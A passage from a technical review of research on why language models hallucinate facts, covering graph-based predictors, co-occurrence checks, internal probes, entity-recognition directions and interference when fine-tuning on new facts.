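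The 28,800 rows of data (1,200 prompts in each of two domains, run on four models under three conditions) come from only 600 base questions. Each question accounts for 48 rows, and versions of the same question share most of their content. A logistic regression with so few predictors can't memorise 600 questions, so this overlap may not inflate the score much. But it does make the result less certain than 28,800 independent answers would, particularly for M9, which has the same value for a given prompt in all 12 combinations of model and condition.

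In a harder test, Shah and colleagues fitted the regression on one domain and applied it to the other. It had an accuracy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.69 when trained on Harry Potter and tested on senators, and 0.59 and 0.65 in the other direction. They acknowledge that the predictor gets worse on an unfamiliar subject, and present it as a way to choose which prompts to examine first. These AUROCs are not clear evidence for the graph, because the unlearning methods lowered recall in both domains, and in the invented example, knowing the model's state alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.71.

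### What changed since an earlier version

The SKEB paper first appeared in October 2025, and an earlier version covered only Harry Potter and WHP. That version describes WHP as gradient ascent, the approach Eldan and Russinovich had rejected. Shah and colleagues later added the senators, GA+KL, the rewriting experiment and the test across domains.

Some of the results also changed direction. In the earlier version's table, correlations between M9 and the models' behaviour grow stronger after unlearning, for example from 0.54 to 0.93 in OPT-2.7B. The current version reports that WHP weakens the correlation with recall. The earlier version is also inconsistent about Llama 2 7B. Its text reports that the correlation for M2 fell from 0.837 to −0.017 after unlearning, but its table shows a rise from −0.02 to 0.84.

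The earlier version reports that more entangled prompts had a higher risk of hallucination, with a correlation of 0.36. Its regression used M3, the average link weight, and had a positive coefficient (+1.47). The current coefficient for WHP, which uses M9, is negative (−0.235). The analyses use different metrics and data, so one doesn't directly refute the other, but the direction of the relationship evidently depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle.

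The earlier version also reports 97.0% test accuracy in predicting hallucination. This looks far better than any result in the current version, but hallucinations were rare in that experiment, at 4.4% for emotional prompts and 11.6% for prompts that appealed to authority. Depending on how the researchers converted these percentages into labels, a rule that never predicted hallucination might have been right about 90% of the time.

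In the earlier version, Shah and colleagues write that their central assumption is that the graph reflects the model's internal representations, that they could not observe neural activations directly, and that correlation doesn't establish causation without an intervention. The rewriting experiment is their response to the last point, but it doesn't test the central assumption, because it changes the prompt and records the answer without measuring any component of the model. Elhelo and colleagues' masks or the vector similarities in CLARE could help test that assumption by showing whether facts about well-connected names also share more parameters or have more similar vectors.

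### Co-occurrence of a subject and its answer

Text statistics may still help predict errors, even though M9 is weak. A more direct statistic is how often the subject of a question and the proposed answer occur together in the training data. If a model says that Draco Malfoy was in Hufflepuff, the number of texts that mention both Draco and Hufflepuff is evidence about whether the answer is right, but his distance from Harry in a graph is not.

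*QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses this idea to decide when a model should look something up. Before the model answers, the system searches a collection of four trillion tokens for the names in the question and treats rare ones as a warning. While the model writes, the system checks whether the names the model links ever occur together in the collection. If they don't, it retrieves relevant documents. On questions that require several facts, the share of exactly correct answers from OLMo 2 models was 5 to 12 percentage points higher with this method than with the best alternatives. Llama, Qwen and GPT models, whose training data is not public, improved by up to 14 points.

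The gain shows that the warnings are useful for deciding when to search, but part of it comes from the retrieved documents. The gain does not measure the share of hallucinations the system catches or the number of false alarms. The method will also miss false claims that link names that often occur together. For example, two senators may often appear in the same sentence because they opposed each other, and a false claim that they sponsored a bill together would pass the check.

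*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA and Gemma models on narrative text containing new facts. The models did reasonably well on simple questions, such as which animal a town is famous for, but poorly when they had to choose the answer from a list, name the town given the animal, or combine the fact with another. The paper concludes that they had mostly learned which words occur together. A model can therefore answer a direct question of the kind used in the SKEB study correctly without having learned the relation between the subject and the answer.

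Graphs can also be used to predict recall from a model's answers about related entities. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to have similar amounts of knowledge about entities that are close together in a knowledge graph, a network of explicit facts such as who was born where. It trained a neural network to estimate a model's knowledge of an entity from its knowledge of the entity's neighbours. This requires testing the model on some of the neighbours first, but the estimate is specific to that model. The M9 score is the same for every model, so it can't explain why one model answers a prompt correctly and another hallucinates.

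## Do wrong answers use the same internal route as right ones?

Researchers comparing a model's internal activity during right and wrong answers have found that many wrong answers draw only weakly on what the model has stored about the subject. These are fairly easy to detect. Other wrong answers involve recall that looks much like the recall behind correct answers, and detectors often miss them.

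### Weak enrichment and failed extraction

In the three-stage account of recall, MLP layers add attributes to the subject's name, and later attention heads extract the attribute the question asks for. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the step that fails when a model hallucinates. They gave Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J fill-in prompts that each had a single correct answer, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Llama 2 was right on 50% of the prompts they analysed, Pythia on 25% and GPT-J on 27%.

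The researchers converted each MLP layer's output at the last token of the subject's name into a ranking of the vocabulary. If the correct answer reached the top 1% in at least one layer, they assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction hallucination. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment hallucination. Extraction hallucinations made up 78% of the errors in Llama 2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

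This threshold is lenient. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, enough to include most major languages, so an error about Merkel's mother tongue could count as failed extraction even if "German" ranked below a dozen other languages.

Yu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They added random noise to the subject's name, kept the noise samples that moved the model towards the correct answer, and swapped the output of one component at a time between the noisy run and the original. For enrichment hallucinations, the most influential components were lower MLP layers at the subject's name. For extraction hallucinations, they were upper attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

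However, noise can't give a model a fact it lacks. It may favour the correct answer just by weakening the link between the subject and the wrong answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the wrong answer gets its support than of where the right one was lost.

The two kinds of error also differ outwardly. The table gives averages over the three models. Association is measured as the similarity between the input vectors for the subject and the answer.

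| Sign | Enrichment hallucinations | Extraction hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Association of the subject with the correct answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of the subject with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that fail to turn the model towards the correct answer | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In extraction hallucinations, the subject is strongly linked to both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly to the wrong one, and a small disturbance is often enough to change which answer the model prefers. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so higher entropy means less certainty. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain in enrichment hallucinations, but the average entropy they report is slightly lower for these.

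They then fine-tuned the models to strengthen the correct answer in the MLP outputs and favour it over the wrong one in the attention outputs. Afterwards, Llama 2 correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions that it had previously got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both kinds of training supplied the correct answers, so the six-point difference is only modest support for the two mechanisms.

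### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

If the subject's links to a wrong answer are strong, the model may produce that answer by ordinary recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. The link can help a model answer one question about him correctly and lead it to say that he was born there in reply to another. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there.)

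The experiment covered four simpler relations: a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each completed 12,293 prompts. For every wrong answer, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If *P* is the set of token probabilities before the intervention, *Q* is the set afterwards and *M* is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

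JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to one name and 20% to another, and blocking attention swaps the two probabilities. *M* then gives each name 50%, and the divergence is 0.28.

The researchers divided wrong answers at the average divergence for correct answers. Those above it are associated hallucinations, which depend on the model's links to the subject. Those below it are unassociated hallucinations, in which the subject's name has less influence on the answer. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associated hallucinations were 16% of its errors. They were 14% of Mistral's.

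Cheang and colleagues next disrupted each stage of recall at every layer in turn. They corrupted the vectors at the subject's name, blocked attention from the name to the last token over five layers at a time, and corrupted the vector at the last token. The layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated hallucinations. All three interventions had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations.

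The researchers acknowledge that their labels make the attention result expected, because they separated the two groups by blocking attention to the name. They regard the other two interventions as independent evidence. But corrupting the name's vectors also deprives the model of the name, and the researchers had already used the labels to select wrong answers that change a lot when that happens.

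The divergence also depends on the model's confidence. Losing the name can completely change a prediction concentrated on one man, but may barely change one spread over hundreds of possible fathers. Predictions had low entropy for correct answers and associated hallucinations and higher entropy for unassociated hallucinations, so some of the contrast between the groups may come from confidence alone.

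Measurements taken without altering the model are better evidence. The vectors at the subject's name were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations in Llama's layers 10–15. At the last token, the vectors for different prompts started out similar because the prompts shared a few templates. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. In the unassociated cases, the model had added less information about the particular person, so the vectors still mostly reflected the template's wording.

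### Why a detector of recall misses some errors

Cheang and colleagues tested detectors separately on each kind of hallucination. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations, and used 200 of each for testing. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
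| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In Mistral, the probe on the last token scored 0.63 and 0.92. The paper gives two different sets of Mistral figures for the name's vectors and for page views, but the gap between the two kinds of hallucination is large in both.

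A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If most of the wrong answers are about people the model has learned little about, weak recall separates them well from the correct answers, so the probe learns to detect weak recall. It will then accept a false answer that the model recalls strongly. Answer probability scores low for a similar reason, since the model assigns the associated hallucinations about the same probability as the correct answers.

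An average over all errors can hide this weakness. The AUROC for a mixed group of errors is the average for its parts, weighted by their size. A detector that scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones would therefore have an AUROC of

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

on Llama's actual mixture. That looks like a good hallucination detector, but it would be a poor one for questions about famous people. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. Unassociated errors were still the majority there, but associated ones had risen from about one error in a hundred to nearly one in three.

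The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect recall and not truth. "Mainly" matters because the last token's vector does contain some information that distinguishes false recall from true recall, though too little for a reliable detector. The AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance.

Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After learning to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new examples.

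### Comparing an answer with its question

The white-box probes in that experiment read the model's activity before it has given an answer. A probe that reads the answer has more information, since it may be able to compare the answer with the question. For *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 12 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models using four question-answering datasets, and examined where the probes' information came from.

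For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they blocked attention from "capital" and "South Carolina" to all later tokens, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If this changed the probe's prediction about the answer, they called the case question-anchored. If not, they called it answer-anchored, meaning that the probe could rely on information in the answer alone.

Any set of verdicts can be divided into those that change and those that don't, so the division isn't evidence of two mechanisms. The researchers therefore added two tests. In one, they took correct answers and replaced the key words in their questions with those from other questions. In the other, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. In both tests, the probe's output changed much more for question-anchored cases. These tests resemble the intervention that defined the groups,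 since all three deprive the model of the original question, but they show that the grouping is stable. Blocking randomly chosen words in the question had little effect, so the probe seems to depend on the subject and relation.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to involve more popular entities. Luo and colleagues infer that models use information from the question when they have learned the fact, and rely on patterns in their own answer when they haven't.

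Another possible explanation is that blocking the question makes every answer look more like a hallucination to the probe. Then only verdicts that were originally "correct" could change. Since the probe is usually right, the question-anchored group would contain more correct answers even if the model processed all answers the same way. Comparing the two groups using only answers that the probe originally judged correct could rule this out.

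The distinction was useful for detection. With Llama 3 8B, an ordinary probe had AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.89, depending on the dataset. Combining separate probes for each pathway raised the range to 0.75–0.92. Adjusting the attention from the answer to the question raised it to 0.79–0.94.

These scores don't necessarily contradict Cheang and colleagues' result that internal signals barely separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. Luo and colleagues report one score for all the errors in a dataset, and a detector could score well overall while missing most associated hallucinations. Their replacement test doesn't show whether a probe can catch these errors either. If another state replaces South Carolina in the question, a probe can reject "Columbia" merely because the answer has little to do with the new state. A harder test would keep South Carolina and change the answer to "Charleston",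 which is strongly linked to the state but isn't its capital.

### Correct answers that a model does not select

The extraction hallucinations that Yu and colleagues described raise the possibility that a model computes the correct answer and then gives another. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this with a stricter criterion in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They asked each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with one to eight billion parameters, 500 questions about entities of varying popularity. They counted a failure when the first token of the correct answer did not rank first among tokens containing a letter or digit.

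They called a failure readable if the correct token, at its strongest point in the middle layers, scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a birthplace, for example, the correct city had to beat other people's birthplaces. They used three ways of reading the layers:

- The logit lens treats a middle layer's vector as if it came from the final layer. It found 23–42% of failures readable, depending on the model.
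- A "tuned" reader first corrects for differences between the middle and final layers, and found 33–43% readable.
- A probe trained to tell correct answers from the alternatives found 27–31% readable.

The same kind of probe trained on random labels found 10–15% readable, close to the 11% expected by chance when one token has to beat eight others. So some failures contain evidence of the correct answer, but the three readers agreed on only 10–16% of them.

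These shares are far below the 70–78% of errors that Yu and colleagues attributed to extraction in Llama 2 and Pythia. The models, questions and token positions differ, but the criterion probably explains much of the gap. Many answers of the right type can reach the top 1% of the vocabulary, but a model needs information about the particular subject to rank the correct one above the alternatives.

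Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final vector. The model selects the correct token if its score exceeds that of the strongest alternative, so the quantity of interest is the margin

*M* = *z*(correct) − *z*(alternative)

Raising the component of the vector that favours the correct token to its median level among successful answers made that token rank first in 83–92% of failures. Random changes of the same size did this in less than 1% of failures, and adjusting only the component for the alternative did it in 3–8%.

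The edit's success doesn't show that the models almost had the answer, because the researchers chose which token to strengthen and so supplied the answer themselves. The edit also worked on failures that weren't readable. When they paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though the difference was statistically clear in only five. Even with the correct first token in place, the full answer was correct in only 31–38% of the failures. Much of the wrong answer depends on steps after the first token.

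A second experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, with 18 to 45 such pairs per model. Ruscio and Thompson copied the last token's vector from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The correct first token then scored highest in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question worked in 0–12% of cases, so the vector carried information about the particular fact.

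They also copied the outputs of only one type of component in the last quarter of the model. Copying MLP outputs restored the answer in 50–90% of cases, and copying attention outputs restored it in 24–64%. Attention outputs from the same fact did clearly better than those from a different fact in only two of the eight models. This fits poorly with Yu and colleagues' conclusion that extraction fails in the upper attention layers. But the studies may involve different errors. All the failures in the copying experiment were facts that the model could produce when the format changed, which Kim and colleagues would call semantic illusions.

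In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers normalised the final vector twice. This distorted several results and led them to conclude that the model families failed in different ways. The revised version withdraws that conclusion.

### Facts the model never learned

*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) claims that each learned fact creates an "attractor basin", a region towards which the model's internal vectors converge however the question is worded. On this account, the model hallucinates when it has not learned a fact, because its vectors then have no basin to enter and no stable endpoint.

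To know exactly what the model had learned, they invented 1,600 identifiers, gave each a five-digit code, and taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training a small set of added weights. They located the centre *m*ᵢ of each basin by averaging the final-layer vectors for that identifier over several prompts. For a new prompt with vector *h*, the margin is the distance to the nearest centre:

δ = minᵢ ‖*h* − *m*ᵢ‖

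δ differs from Ruscio and Thompson's margin, which compares the scores of two tokens. At the first digit of the answer, δ was below 32 for learned identifiers and above 104 for hallucinations about unseen ones. Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the entropy of the model's prediction.

In practice, δ outperforms entropy by more than those scores indicate. About 13% of the hallucinations had almost no entropy, so an entropy threshold strict enough to catch every hallucination would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers. A δ threshold could catch every hallucination without rejecting any correct answers.

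But the learned identifiers in the test had helped to define the centres, which partly explains their short distance to the nearest one. The test nearly amounts to checking whether an identifier is on a list of those the model was trained on, and outside an experiment nobody has such a list for everything a model has learned.

The result also depends on the layer and on how the researchers trained the added weights. With a different training procedure, the margin separated learned from unseen identifiers perfectly in layers 29 and 30, but its AUROC fell to 0.725 at layer 36, the final layer.

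The claim that hallucinations have no endpoint fits only about half of the cases. Of 60 unseen identifiers tracked while the model wrote its answers, 31 moved into the basin of a learned code and 29 never settled. The 31 had lower entropy (0.16 bits versus 0.44), so the model was more confident when it ended up in a region that belonged to another fact. Those cases resemble associated hallucinations more than missing memories.

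The margin did worse when a model had learned an identifier's code but the prompt gave a different code. In 96% of these cases, the nearest centre was the one for the identifier in question, whether or not the model answered correctly, and no measure taken at the first digit had an AUROC above 0.75. Like the probes that missed associated hallucinations, the margin can show that the model has stored something relevant without showing that the answer will be right.

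Liang and colleagues also tested the original model on 196 ordinary factual questions and report an AUROC of 1.000 for the margin and 0.622 for entropy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the margin scored 0.858 and entropy 0.656. They attribute the margin's drop to reasoning questions for which the model has no memorised answer. Memorised misconceptions could also contribute, since a model that has often read a false claim may have a basin for it.

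The model refused to answer questions about unknown identifiers before the training on codes, but invented codes for them afterwards. Whether a missing fact leads to a hallucination therefore depends on what the model does when it doesn't recognise the subject.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction in the sum is called a latent.

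The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Each latent then received a separation score:

*s* = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. The latents that worked best across all four types were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Similar latents exist in Llama 3.1 8B.

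To see whether these directions influence behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the residual stream of the chat version of each model:

*x*(new) = *x* + α*d*

Here *d* is the direction and α sets its strength. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

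The added vector was about twice as long as the vector already in the residual stream, so these were drastic changes. In a gentler test that supports the same conclusion, the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. They had found this direction in the base model, before its chat training, which suggests that the training repurposed an existing signal.

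The directions also affect recall. Attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. This could explain why Cheang and colleagues found that unassociated hallucinations draw so little on the subject's name. A model that doesn't recognise a name retrieves little from it, and if it also fails to refuse, it makes up a plausible answer.

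A model can recognise an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. A player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets others wrong. When a question is about an attribute the model gets wrong, recognising the player would still discourage refusal and direct attention to the name, which could allow an associated hallucination. The refusal training results are consistent with this, since Llama learned to decline questions that led to unassociated hallucinations much more easily than those that led to associated ones. Measuring the known-entity direction on both kinds of hallucination would test this more directly.

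Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal inside chat models that an attempted answer would be wrong. In an older model, Gemma 2B, they found a latent that responds to text about unknown or undisclosed things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activation just before the model answered separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.732 on held-out questions. They left out questions about basketball players because the model refused almost all of them. The remaining questions still mixed familiar and unfamiliar entities, so detecting unfamiliar names may account for much of the latent's score.

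## Do facts that share representations interfere and cause hallucinations?

In an associated hallucination, the model links the subject to a wrong answer about as strongly as it links subjects to correct answers. Interference could produce such links, because learning a fact about one subject may change the model's answer about another subject that it represents similarly. To show that overlap causes errors, an experiment has to change how much the facts overlap and count the errors that follow, and few experiments do this.

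### Interference in a two-dimensional memory

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain interference with a linear associative memory, which stores many facts in one matrix *W*. Each subject *x* has a key *k*ₓ, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*ᵧ. Storing a fact adds the product of its answer vector and its key to the matrix:

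*W* = Σ *u*(answer) *k*(subject)ᵀ

To look up a subject, the memory multiplies *W* by the subject's key and compares the result with each answer vector:

*s*ᵧ(*x*) = *u*ᵧ · *Wk*ₓ

The answer with the highest score wins.

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Let Italy's vector be (1, 0), Greece's vector (0, 1) and Milan's key (1, 0). Storing the fact that Milan is in Italy gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and looking up Milan returns a score of 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece.

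Suppose we also store an invented town, Bergadena, as being in Greece, with the key (0.8, 0.6). The keys for Milan and Bergadena both have length 1, so their overlap is their dot product, 0.8. The bottom row of the matrix becomes (0.8, 0.6), which raises Milan's score for Greece to 0.8. Adding a second invented Greek town, with the key (0.8, −0.6), raises it to 1.6.

| Facts in the memory | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
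|---|---|---|
| Milan only | 1 | 0 |
| Milan and Bergadena | 1 | 0.8 |
| Milan, Bergadena and the other Greek town | 1 | 1.6 |
| Milan and a Greek place with the key (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

With both towns stored, the memory returns Greece for Milan. Milan's score for Italy has not changed and the correct fact is still in the matrix, but the combined leakage from the two towns, whose keys are similar to Milan's, outweighs it. A place whose key is at right angles to Milan's does not interfere.

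Real training adjusts the matrix in small steps. For a new fact with key *k*(new) and answer *a*, Kaplan and colleagues show that one step changes an old subject's score for answer *y* by

η [*u*ᵧ · (*u*ₐ − *ū*)] × [*k*(new) · *k*(old)]

Here η is the learning rate, and *ū* is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The steps shrink as the model learns the new fact, because *ū* approaches *u*ₐ. The old subject appears in the formula only through the overlap between the keys.

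Summing over all the new facts, they estimate the chance of forgetting an old one as

P(forget) ≈ *g*(*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*)))

where *g* is a decreasing function, *m* is the correct answer's original lead over its nearest rival, *d* is the number of dimensions and *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps. For Milan and the two Greek towns, *S* is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and facts with a small lead should be the most vulnerable.

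The derivation assumes that the new facts all have different answers and that none of them shares the old fact's answer. Kaplan and colleagues break this assumption in their experiments, since many of the invented places share a country. They use the theory only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

### New facts with familiar-looking names

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which often contains facts the model doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They therefore measure forgetting and leave out facts the model never knew.

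They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 real facts that it already answered reliably and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. The model's accuracy on other known facts reached 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it memorised the new facts. Without the new facts in training, accuracy ended at 96%. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding the new facts lowered accuracy by 11–12 points.

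This comparison shows that learning new facts caused the errors in ordinary pretrained models. To test whether overlap was responsible, the researchers invented places and assigned each one a random country. Some places had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions had the same wording in both conditions, and the model learned all the new facts.

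With a million places that had name-like names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With identifiers instead of names, it fell by at most 4 points at any size from a thousand places to a million. A simple shortage of storage should have caused forgetting in both cases. The type of answer made little difference. In a separate comparison using name-like names, the loss was 38 points when the answers were real countries and 41 points when they were random labels.

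The researchers also created intermediate conditions by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors for the invented places and those for real cities. They also trained a probe to recognise cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Probability of being a city, according to the probe | Accuracy lost on known facts |
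|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the researchers set the overlap themselves, measured it before training and then counted the errors. The experiment also used a pretrained model, though the new facts were artificial and concerned only one relation.

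Changing the names may have changed more than the overlap between stored facts. A model can often guess the country of a town it has never encountered from the spelling of the town's name. The name-like places reuse pieces of real names but have random countries, so training on them teaches the model that spelling is a poor guide to location. Accuracy on real cities could fall partly because the model stops using spelling as a clue.

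Two more specific predictions from the linear memory could help settle this. The forgotten facts should be those whose keys are closest to the new keys, and the wrong answers should tend to be the countries attached to those new keys. Kaplan and colleagues compare average accuracy between conditions and report neither result. Predicting hallucination would require results for individual facts, because a predictor must identify which answers will go wrong after the same training.

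The formula also fails across datasets of different sizes if the published similarities are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers would give an average *S* of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places could give at most 10,000, even if every overlap were 1. The identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but forgetting was at most 4 points with identifiers and 10.3 with name-like places. Raw cosine similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, because vectors inside language models often have a large component in common. It ranks the four conditions correctly when the number of facts is the same, but that isn't enough to make it a general measure of risk.

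The prediction about vulnerable facts was better supported. Facts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally recalled correctly under only some prompts lost about 21 points of accuracy, compared with 13 for reliably known facts. But accuracy on facts that were never the model's top answer in the initial tests started at about 15% and changed little when fine-tuning included new facts. It fell to 4–5% when fine-tuning used only well-known facts, so overlap with new facts is not the only way fine-tuning can impair recall.

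### Keeping the old answers in place

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the vectors for known subjects in layer 14, halfway through the model. In every condition, the vectors changed direction by about 5%, on a scale based on cosine similarity, as the model learned the question format. The change then stayed at about 5% when the new facts used identifiers, but grew to 11% when they used name-like keys.

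The drift fits interference, but not the simplest linear memory, in which the keys stay fixed and only the matrix changes. In the real model, the vectors for known places moved away from those for the new places, so some forgetting might come from changes in the keys themselves.

To reduce forgetting, the researchers used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch, a single pass through the data, on known facts. They saved a copy and then added a penalty to the rest of the training:

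*L* = *L*(task) + λ KL(saved copy ‖ current model)

The penalty compares the two models' token probabilities on the training questions, and λ sets its weight. With the penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts, but its accuracy on known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 without the penalty.

Several methods that restrict changes to the weights helped much less than self-distillation. Final accuracy on known facts was 80–83% with those methods, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues argue that interference acts through the scores of competing answers, so a penalty on answer probabilities can counter it more directly. In a test with name-like places, they applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens that were most likely under the saved copy of the model. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3, while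 applying the penalty to 76 random tokens had no effect. This supports the idea that competition between plausible answers matters, but a penalty that preserves the old answer probabilities could also protect against damage unrelated to overlapping keys.

The problem was smaller in more realistic training. The researchers fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts rose above the original model's, then fell 7.4 points from its peak. It ended 2.6 points below the original, a loss of about six of the 229 test questions. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the original. The researchers did not vary the overlap between facts in this test, so it is better evidence that self-distillation helps than that overlap causes the loss.

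### Less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They found that learning new facts makes a model pay less attention to the name in a question and rely more on the surrounding words.

The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They further trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. To introduce new knowledge, they replaced the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as university, with questions about the remaining 1,000 people, who had not appeared in the earlier training. They measured hallucination as how much less accurate the model was on known facts than a model trained only on known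 people.

Accuracy fell by more than half on the affected attribute, and it also fell on other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. A small number of new facts lowered accuracy much more when training included no known facts about the same attribute. Keeping known facts about each attribute in training therefore mattered more than the overall proportion of new facts.

The researchers measured attention to the person's name in layers 12–24 as the model began to state the attribute. Both attention and accuracy fell as the share of new facts rose. To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. The penalty substantially reduced the errors on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions.

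However, attention to the names in the Wikidata questions fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. Dang and colleagues point out that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty suppresses this increase too. In a model trained only on known facts, the penalty reduced attention to names by 9.21% and accuracy by 3.67%. This may explain why attention fell further, but the amount of attention to names can't by itself explain why accuracy improved. The penalty restricted everything the attention layers produced, so it may have prevented other damage.

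Dang and colleagues also tried adding known facts at the end of training, a method they call KnownPatch. When these facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Mixing the same facts in throughout training helped less. KnownPatch also reduced errors for attributes that the added facts didn't cover.

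Another experiment varied how much the wording of the questions and reasoning overlapped. The researchers trained the model on new facts in one reasoning task, then tested it on known facts in versions of the task that had similar or different wording and the same or different meaning.

| Test task, compared with the training task | Share of tokens in common | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 25.57% |
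| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.80% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.61% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.65% |
| Different wording and meaning | 0.52 | 5.90% |

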